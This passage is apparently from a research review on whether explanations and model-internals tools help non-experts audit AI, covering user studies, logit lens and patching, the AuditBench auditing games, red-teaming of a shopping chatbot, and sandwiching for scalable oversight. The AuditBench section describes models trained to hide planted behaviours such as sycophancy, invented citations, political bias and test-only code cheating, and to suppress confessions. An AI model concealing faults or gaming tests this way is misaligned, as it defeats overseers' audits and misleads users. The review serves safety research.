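Specialists still did most of the technical work. For the skin cancer audit, they rebuilt or adapted five classifiers, two of which they extracted from Android apps. They also trained ten generators, each of which took a week to a month on one graphics card. The developers of some other prominent classifiers refused to share their weights, so the team could not audit those models. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes the lead researcher, Alex DeGrave, as a doctoral student who was also training as a physician. A hospital without anyone who understood both fields might find the audit much harder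 to repeat. An additive model requires less work, but somebody has to choose it before training begins.

Simpler tests have also revealed shortcuts in medical models. DeGrave describes how other researchers compared a skin cancer system's answers before and after applying surgeons' purple marking ink to patients' skin, and found that the system relied partly on the ink. Others found the reliance on chest drains by comparing results for different groups of patients. These methods don't need a generator, but someone has to suspect a specific feature, such as the ink or the drain, before testing for it.

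A model may use patterns that no expert can name. Models can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult, and can predict a patient's race from X-rays, though researchers have not been able to explain how. If a counterfactual image changed such a pattern, a doctor might see no difference, or notice only an unimportant change that accompanied it.

A fairer test of unknown flaws would combine Adebayo and colleagues' planted shortcuts with the skin cancer audit's counterfactual pictures. Researchers could train some classifiers with a hidden shortcut and others without one, then show dermatologists counterfactual pairs from both. The researchers would count how often the dermatologists named the shortcut and how often they reported one that wasn't there. Comparing these results with those of a second group, who saw only ordinary photographs and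 the classifiers' answers, would show whether the generated pictures helped enough to justify the months of computing.

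## Why do explanations raise confidence more than accuracy?

Explanations often make people more confident in a model's answer without making them better at noticing its mistakes. Explanations from LIME and TreeInterpreter raised fraud analysts' confidence ratings but did not improve their decisions. A misleading summary led most of the law students who saw it to accept a bail model that relied on race. This happens partly because an explanation can look sensible almost as often when a model is wrong as when it is right.

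### What a sensible-looking heatmap is worth

Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses and gets 20 wrong. Its heatmaps look sensible for 90% of the right diagnoses and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Map looks sensible | Map looks odd | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 18% | 33% | 20% |

A sensible map only lowers the chance of an error from 20% to about 18%. An odd map raises it to 33%, so the answer is still probably right. A doctor who rejected every answer with an odd map would catch four of the 20 errors and throw out eight right answers.

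The same calculation works for any model if it uses odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sensible})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{sensible})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{sensible}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{sensible}\mid\text{right})}$$

In the example, a sensible map multiplies the odds of an error by just 0.8/0.9, which lowers them from 0.25 to about 0.22. If only 20% of the wrong answers had sensible maps, a sensible map would lower the chance of an error to about 5%.

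A map therefore helps only to the extent that it looks different when the model is wrong. The doctor in the example would see a sensible map in 88 of 100 cases and might feel reassured each time, although the risk of a wrong answer had barely changed. To judge how much reassurance is justified, someone would have to measure how often maps look sensible when the model is wrong, using cases with known diagnoses.

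### Scrambled charts that still made sense

When an explanation fits what people already believe, they tend to assume it describes what the model did. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Participants saw charts of how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For about half the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential, and vice versa.

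Participants rated the scrambled explanations about as reasonable as the real ones, and the scrambling did not clearly change how ready for use they thought the model was. One participant who saw scrambled charts said that a college education, a full-time private-sector job and marriage pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". This reasoning was plausible but did not describe how the model worked.

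The scrambling did make participants less confident that the model itself was reasonable. Many seem to have sensed a problem without becoming less willing to use the model.

### Extra detail that hides a mistake

Even a completely faithful explanation can make an error harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price.

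Seeing the weights of this simple model helped people predict the price it would give. The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overvalued because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. But in the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

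Participants in the first experiment rated their confidence a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for the simple, visible model than for a hidden model with eight features, although they followed both equally closely. The second experiment found no clear difference in confidence.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the strange layout, and two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before learning there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. They corrected the model more than people without the message, and those who saw the weights did about as well as those who did not.

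The participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. The experiments also did not measure whether the weights help people find systematic flaws. The researchers chose the odd apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. An auditor could look for flaws the same way, even if the weights distract people who are judging a single price.

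Shen and Huang (2020) found in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* that heatmaps made people worse at guessing how a network had mislabeled a photograph. They showed 150 crowd workers photographs that the network had misclassified. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Some also saw five heatmaps, made with three methods including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

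In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without them. In a second, better controlled experiment, separate groups judged the same 200 photographs and scored 63% with heatmaps and 73% without. There, heatmaps lowered accuracy from 84% to 66% when the network had confused things that look alike. The drop was just as large, from 59% to 41%, when the network had probably relied on the setting, such as answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one.

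The workers without heatmaps did not necessarily understand the network better. The other four options came at random from a list of 1,000 labels, so a worker could often succeed by choosing the label that best matched the object in the photograph. Seeing five heatmaps at once may have distracted workers from that strategy. The study did not measure confidence, so it shows only that explanations can reduce accuracy.

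### Settling for a good-enough answer

An explanation can also lead people to stop looking for a better one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about an income dataset and a model trained on it. One group had ordinary programming tools, and four groups had ready-made explanations, either as fixed charts or in interactive software. Some wrong options were written to seem plausible, such as the claim that the model predicted a low income because the person had never married.

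The group with ordinary tools spent about 20 minutes on the questions and answered 59% correctly. The groups with ready-made explanations spent three to five minutes and answered 41% to 44% correctly, but were more confident in their answers. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or choosing an option that seems good enough instead of comparing all the options.

The researchers had hoped that interactive software would encourage people to think harder. Participants who used it reported more mental effort and asked for more hints than those with fixed charts, but were no more accurate.

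The first group averaged about three right answers out of five and the others about two, a difference of less than one question per person. The first group also had some access to explanations, since participants could write code to produce them or find them in the hints. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people had to seek out with explanations already on the screen. Producing a chart may itself teach people what it means.

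### Can a meaningless explanation reassure people?

Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, describe an earlier experiment in which randomly generated heatmaps increased people's trust in an AI's advice. A random map contains no information about the answer, so simply having an explanation must have reassured them. Peters and colleagues point out that participants may not have noticed when the advice was wrong, or may have noticed and followed it anyway.

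Meaningless explanations do not always raise confidence. The placebo lists did not raise the fraud analysts' confidence, perhaps because it is easy to see that a named feature is irrelevant. A random patch of colour on a photograph may be harder to recognise as nonsense. If so, heatmaps would be riskier than named features, though no experiment described here compares the two directly.

### Does machine-learning training protect people?

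Like doctors, engineers trust these tools too much. Before their 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine the income data with SHAP or with the graphs of an additive model. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. In one, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at that age.

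Four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The larger survey had similar results. All participants had access to a tutorial, but for each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores represented. About two thirds still rated the model favourably for deployment.

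Experience seemed to help a little. Survey participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them better (a correlation of 0.49). But the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the 2024 experiment found no sign that experience stopped people from settling for a plausible answer.

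Neither study included domain experts, so they cannot show whether a doctor would be easier to mislead than an engineer. An economist with no knowledge of machine learning might have found a jump in income at age 38 absurd.

### Experiments in which explanations improved performance

In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) found that highlighted words helped crowd workers decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each review had three highlighted words, chosen to explain a model's answer, but the workers never saw that answer. Schmidt and Biessmann chose the words with either LIME or COVAR, a simpler method that finds words that tend to occur when the model predicts a given category.

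| Highlights | Accuracy | Seconds per review | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 8.9 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 81.7% | 7.2 | 0.96 |
| COVAR | 84.5% | 6.7 | 1.22 |

Workers also sorted book descriptions into nine categories faster and more accurately, although accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 64.5% with LIME and 65.9% with COVAR.

To combine speed and accuracy, Schmidt and Biessmann calculated how much information the workers' labels carried about the correct ones per second of work. On film reviews, this rate more than doubled with COVAR, from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second. They call this a doubling of audit productivity, but the workers were labelling texts, not looking for faults in a model. The model was right about 87% of the time, more often than the workers were on their own, so anything that hinted at its answer would probably have improved theirs.

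The trust coefficient helps separate better judgement from copying. If $H$ is the workers' labels, $M$ the model's answers, $Y$ the correct labels and $t$ the average time taken, the coefficient is:

$$\bar T=\frac{I(H,M)/t}{I(H,Y)/t}$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about another. A coefficient above 1 means the workers' labels revealed more about the model's answers than about the correct ones. COVAR's coefficient exceeded 1 on film reviews, so the highlights that improved accuracy most also led workers to repeat the model's mistakes. Random highlights, which the researchers tried only on the books, produced the lowest coefficient, 0.67.

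A much larger experiment provides better evidence that explanations can help people correct themselves. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 crowd workers whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the worker was not. They also helped workers correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI had made the same mistake. However, these were lay people reading a radiologist's description of a scan, which is much easier than judging the scan itself.

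### When an explanation is cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. Some researchers instead attribute overreliance to biases that are hard to change. The paper reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. When a maze is difficult, following a suggested route to see whether it hits a wall takes much less work than finding a route.

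Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer earns a $1 bonus for catching an error. A check that catches every error earns 20 cents on average, so a reviewer who values the effort of checking at 30 cents will accept every answer. The reviewer would have a reason to check if the bonus were $2, or if an explanation reduced the effort to 10 cents' worth.

Participants in the apartment and income experiments earned a fixed amount no matter how careful they were. The experiments may therefore overstate how often people miss errors when more is at stake. But a doctor with a full waiting room has a strong reason not to spend long on each explanation.

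*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI cites and see whether it supports the claim. But a radiologist who sees a heatmap over a shadow still has to decide whether the shadow is a tumour, which was the original task.

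Easy verification also changes the calculation in the heatmap example, because far fewer wrong answers still look sensible after a check. If an AI invents a case, the citation may look convincing, but a lawyer who looks it up will find nothing. An answer that passes such a check therefore deserves more confidence.

### Step-by-step answers for radiologists

Language models can write out reasons for a doctor to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (a list of the five most likely conditions,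 with short justifications), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

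The changes are relative to the control group. The AI's accuracy for the differential diagnosis counts only the first condition on the list, and the full list included the correct condition 80% of the time. The last column gives a range where the researchers reported separate figures for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those given plain answers (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with reasoning and with plain answers, so the figures support this conclusion only in comparison with the differential diagnosis, which may have discouraged radiologists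 from considering conditions not on the list.

Some of the advantage over plain answers probably came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with plain answers, and that one extra patient could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant effect when the researchers considered only cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. They note that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

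The three groups that used AI found its advice about equally helpful, so their opinions would not have reliably shown which format worked best. The AI alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists.

The experiment provides evidence about the model's outputs, not its internals. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning as part of the answer, and that reasoning may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis. A radiologist may find a mistake in the diagnosis by checking the reasoning against the scan and medical knowledge, but cannot use the reasoning to confirm what the model relied on.

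### What warnings, reflection and training achieve

The message about bathrooms worked because people learned from it which apartment was unusual and why. A general warning may have little effect, as it did on people in the dog-breed experiment who saw only the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. That model could give a doctor a specific warning, but it would not flag a mistake on a patient who looked ordinary.

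Asking people to answer before they see the model's advice makes them examine the case themselves, and it seems to have helped in the apartment experiment. But it may also make them less willing to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Whether a hospital should require a first answer may therefore depend on whether it worries more about doctors following wrong advice or ignoring right advice.

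Reflection can take other forms. Just encouraging loan officers to question an AI's recommendations improved their decisions. The interactive software in the 2024 experiment gave people more to do but did not make them question their answers.

There is less evidence about training. The data scientists' tutorials explained how the charts worked, but few participants could then say what the scores meant. In the apartment experiments, people first practiced on up to ten apartments and saw the real price after each. Those who saw the weights still missed the problem with the bathrooms in three of the four experiments. Training for doctors might be more promising if it used wrong diagnoses with convincing heatmaps to teach them how often a sensible map accompanies a mistake. Researchers could test this by measuring whether doctors then caught more errors on new patients without rejecting more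 correct answers.

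## Can people without AI training inspect a language model, and does it reveal more than questioning it?

A lawyer can audit a chatbot by asking it questions. Examining its internals takes more time and skill, so it is worthwhile only if the lawyer can understand the results and the results reveal faults that questions would miss. Researchers have tested whether people with no AI training can learn from tools that show a language model's internals and, in separate experiments, whether access to internals helps an AI system find hidden faults.

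### Reading a model's state as words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. At every layer, it holds a list of activations for each token, which is the model's state at that point. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step early. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state for token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the lens calculates:

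$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,h_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a vocabulary has only three words, and a state in the middle of the model gives "Paris" a score of 3, "the" a score of 2 and "Rome" a score of 1. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the lens would display "Paris".

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a web page that lets people without a machine-learning background use the lens on large models. The page shows a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer, and each cell contains the most probable word at that point. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the token "Tower" at layer 20 of a 70-billion-parameter model.

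The words are only an approximation, because training never required the earlier states to work with $W_U$. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes that the results can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and treats them as a sign of what someone can decode from a state, not as direct evidence of cause. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in more than half the layers of two models, the top word was often the word the model had been given. Later layers can also discard a word that ranked highly in earlier ones. A lawyer who saw "guilty" in a middle layer might conclude that the model had prejudged a case, even if the word had no effect on its answer.

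### Copying a state from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer. The user runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The user then drags the layer-20 state for "Tower" onto the last token of "Colosseum" at the same layer. The software replaces the original state with the copy and reruns the Colosseum prompt. Later layers calculate from the copied state, and the model now answers "Paris".

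The change shows that the copied state contained enough information to turn one answer into the other. It doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same layer would matter for another pair of landmarks. Researchers test both by repeating the experiment across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. If copying the state doesn't change the answer, the information may be somewhere else, or the prompts may be badly matched. A beginner may not be able to distinguish either case from a fault in the tool.

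### Thirteen philosophy students

Before building the web page, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students ran prepared code on a smaller model, then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One of them, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

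That student could not see how to use the method "to draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". The result from one prompt might reflect a stereotype or a coincidence, and the student would have needed many similar prompts to tell which. Another student generated many variants, but then had too many graphs to read. The students could ask good questions but had trouble designing experiments to answer them.

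The students also found the results hard to evaluate. Some said their trust in the logit lens came from talking to the instructors, not from its output. Several students who had been the most confident that they could explain how language models write text became less confident. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a correction, since the same students were making competent observations.

### A trial with 61 people

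For the main trial, the researchers recruited people online who had no formal AI background. They randomly assigned 32 of the 61 participants in the analysis to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial on the parts of a language model. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how these models produce text and rated their own understanding of nine topics.

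| | PatchLens | Architecture tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of right answers (of 13) | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Average self-rated understanding (of 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Topics where self-ratings exceeded accuracy (of 9) | 6 | 1 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in right answers between the PatchLens and tutorial groups was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the tutorial may have taught much more than PatchLens and is unlikely to have taught much less. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the term "weights", which PatchLens did not teach. The tutorial group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start.

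The two groups rated their understanding about equally, although the PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly. This resembles the overconfidence of the data scientists who misread SHAP charts, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers compared ratings with accuracy by converting a five-point scale into percentages, and they note that a rating of 3 does not necessarily mean 50%.

The prompts participants wrote are more encouraging, because an auditor has to think of new tests. Most participants adapted the tutorial's examples instead of inventing new kinds of questions. After a lesson showed that the model knows only what is in its prompt and its training, one person asked it, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". A lesson for doctors could supply similar templates for testing a medical model, such as a pair of prompts that differ only in the patient's age.

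The trial tested learning rather than auditing, since nobody had to find a fault in the model or decide whether an answer was wrong. Participants also took no test beforehand, so the trial can't show how much either group learned. Knowing how a model works may not make people better at judging its answers. Lincroft and colleagues cite one study in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limits did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its right ones. In another study they cite, a two-hour workshop did improve people's judgement of AI responses.

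### Personality charts for chatbots

Few tools show a model's internals to the public. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces, of which only three are for lay users. One of them, TalkTuner, shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user's demographics and lets the user change those inferences. The other two predict a chatbot's personality from its activations.

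Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, made the earlier of these personality tools for people who design their own chatbots. To measure a trait such as empathy, they averaged a small model's activations when its instructions told it to be empathetic, and subtracted the average when its instructions told it to be detached. The result is a direction $b$. If $a$ is the list of activations at the end of the user's own instructions, the score is:

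$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

With two activations, for example, $a=(3,1)$ and $b=(4,3)$ give a score of 15/5 = 3. The software rescales the scores and displays them as a circular chart of traits, including toxicity and sycophancy.

Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support, and some of them saw the chart before talking to it. Their predictions of its personality differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. The researchers did not compare the predictions with the chatbot's conversations, so this does not show that people misjudged how it would behave. Some scores were also unreliable. In a check using instructions written to produce different levels of each trait, the scores for hallucination (making things up) tracked the intended level poorly ($R^2$ = 0.34, where 1 would be perfect).

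People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more but did not revise its instructions more often. This is discouraging for auditing, since the chart was supposed to help them notice and fix unwanted traits.

A follow-up study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), had a better result. People were better at judging a chatbot's behaviour over a whole conversation when the chart kept updating than when it covered a single turn. By the end, people without a chart had become more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while those with a chart had not. A display of internals can therefore limit people's confidence as well as raise it.

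### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Auditing games can show whether inspecting a model's internals reveals faults that questioning it would not. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for such games by training copies of Llama 3.3, an open language model. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

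The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore rewrote these confessions to remove the admission and trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the rest to prefer the rewritten answers to the original confessions, and this second method was better at preventing admissions.

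The auditor was also an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse normally with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that at least one described it.

Three of the extra tools only changed how the auditor questioned the model. The auditor could give the model raw text to continue, ask it to write the user's next message, or write the start of its answer for it. These are still output audits, although they require more control than an ordinary chat window allows. Other tools used the model's internals, including the logit lens, sparse autoencoder features and "activation oracles", which describe activations in words. The researchers also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction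 to the model's activations to push it towards honesty or confession.

### Better questions beat access to internals

The auditor found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of investigations when it used only ordinary conversation. The three questioning tools made almost no difference when the auditor wrote the prompts itself. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for each tool, the success rate rose to 58.0% with raw text, 53.2% with imitated users and 51.6% with chosen opening words.

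No tool that used the internals did as well overall. On the models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that were less likely to reveal their secrets, success was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with ordinary conversation. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the auditor. The experiment did not include activation patching.

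Access to internals did help with some behaviours. One set of models argued against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In a version trained on documents, the auditor found this bias in one of 16 investigations using conversation alone, eight using sparse autoencoder features and 14 using activation oracles. The features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But it succeeded 15 times when it had either raw text or chosen opening words and a second model to write the prompts.

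The auditor also missed good clues. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A professional programmer might have recognised the clue and known what to test.

### Would people get the same results?

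Experts could do better than this AI auditor by understanding a clue it overlooked, or worse because they would tire of reading lists of features for every token in 50 prompts. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might also make better use of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier games with human auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, teams that could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Access to internals may therefore help more with some faults than it does on average in AuditBench. Neither game compared people with AI training to people without it.

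The scoring was also generous. An auditor that made nine false accusations and one correct one counted as successful, even though someone in a hospital would have to investigate all ten.

Planted faults may also differ from those that arise naturally. Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about interpretability tools tested on planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that developed gradually.

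*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on faults that nobody had planted. In one example, a model explained code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min", and 26 of its 30 answers misstated the range of numbers the function could produce. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 did. The original names had apparently caused the errors.

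The researchers gave an AI system conversations like this one and asked it to predict whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some versions of the system could also read the model's activations through labelled features or descriptions in words. None of these tools improved its predictions, and this held for AI systems from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why similar tools had helped with planted faults. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, that word may show up in its activations although it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything that seems out of place. When parameter names mislead a model, the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. The tools usually showed both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. Among the changes that did affect the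 behaviour, the connection was explicit in the descriptions of activations in only 0.6% of cases.

Activation patching might reveal such a connection, but the researchers excluded it because changing the internals would be close to running the experiment whose result the system had to predict. The study also covers only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, so a programmer could rename the parameters and see what happens. Inspecting internals might be more useful when no prompt edit can answer the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

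Feature labels might also reveal a shortcut that nobody would think to ask about. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) rebuilt software for detecting AI-written text so that it used only features with reliable labels. One influential feature in a detector for academic peer reviews responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 reviews written by people and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. An instructor could understand that label and object that punctuation is poor evidence of cheating, but the researchers read the labels themselves and did not test whether instructors would notice the problem.

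### Seventy-one people with twelve minutes each way

Questioning a model is also hard for beginners. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by giving dangerous advice or inventing product details. Most had never done this kind of testing, although some studied computer science or AI. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI help for 12 minutes, and about half had the AI's help first. The AI suggested prompts, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports.

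On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts made the chatbot fail without the AI's help, and 14.2% did with it. Thirty students did better with the AI and six did worse. The other 35 never made the chatbot fail, with or without help. These percentages can't be compared with AuditBench's, because they are based on single attempts instead of whole investigations, and nobody knows how many faults the chatbot had.

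The suggested prompts seem to have helped much as the varied prompts in AuditBench did. Students tried more kinds of attack, and 24 said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had. Even the prompts they wrote themselves succeeded more often in the session with AI help (12.9%, compared with 4.4% in the other session). Six students said the suggestions also narrowed their thinking, and one began writing prompts in the AI's style.

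The AI's help with judging answers had a more worrying effect. The AI reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. Students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those 275. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted that with the AI's help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

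The students were not specialists in the products they asked about, so the study can't show how much specialist knowledge would help. A pharmacist, for example, might have been less willing to accept the AI's conclusion about whether a supplement could replace a patient's medicine. The study suggests that software should help experts think of questions without telling them what to conclude from the answers.

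## What part can domain experts play in scalable oversight?

A pathologist can compare a model's diagnosis with the tissue, but may have no way to check its prediction that a patient will respond to a new drug. If the pathologist learned that the prediction depended on which laboratory had stained the slide, they would have reason to distrust it even without knowing the right answer. Model internals matter to scalable oversight because people who can't check an answer may still be able to check how the model reached it.

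Suppose two models give the same answers in every case people can check, but only one works as intended. Checking those answers can't tell the models apart, so an auditor would have to look at how each model produces them. Samuel Marks calls this "cognition-based oversight" in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024). It can only partly replace checking the answers, because a model that considers the right things can still reach the wrong conclusion.

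### Sandwiching a model between two groups of people

To measure how well people oversee a model that outperforms them, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-specialists and that of specialists. The non-specialists try to get reliable answers from the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists score the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then judge the advice.

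*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified scalable oversight experiment in which an answer key replaced the specialists. Participants could question a language model however they liked. One group answered exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, too little time to read it all.

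| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. Their average confidence, which roughly matched their accuracy, rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the story questions. But on the 84 exam questions where their combined vote had 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

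The results come from four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person in each group who outperformed the model alone. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in a real case of scalable oversight. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who want software written but lack the expertise to check it.

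Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study could only talk to the model, not inspect its internals. The researchers suggest that interpretability tools might elicit more of a model's knowledge. An experiment to test this would need one group that only questions the model and another that also sees evidence from its internals. A third group could see internal evidence taken from a different question, as a placebo. Nobody should see the correct answers until the end.

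Domain experts usually do the scoring in a sandwiching experiment. To learn how experts would cope with a model that knows more than they do, researchers would have to give them the non-specialists' job of overseeing the model. For instance, family doctors could oversee a model that diagnoses rare cancers, with biopsy results as the answer key.

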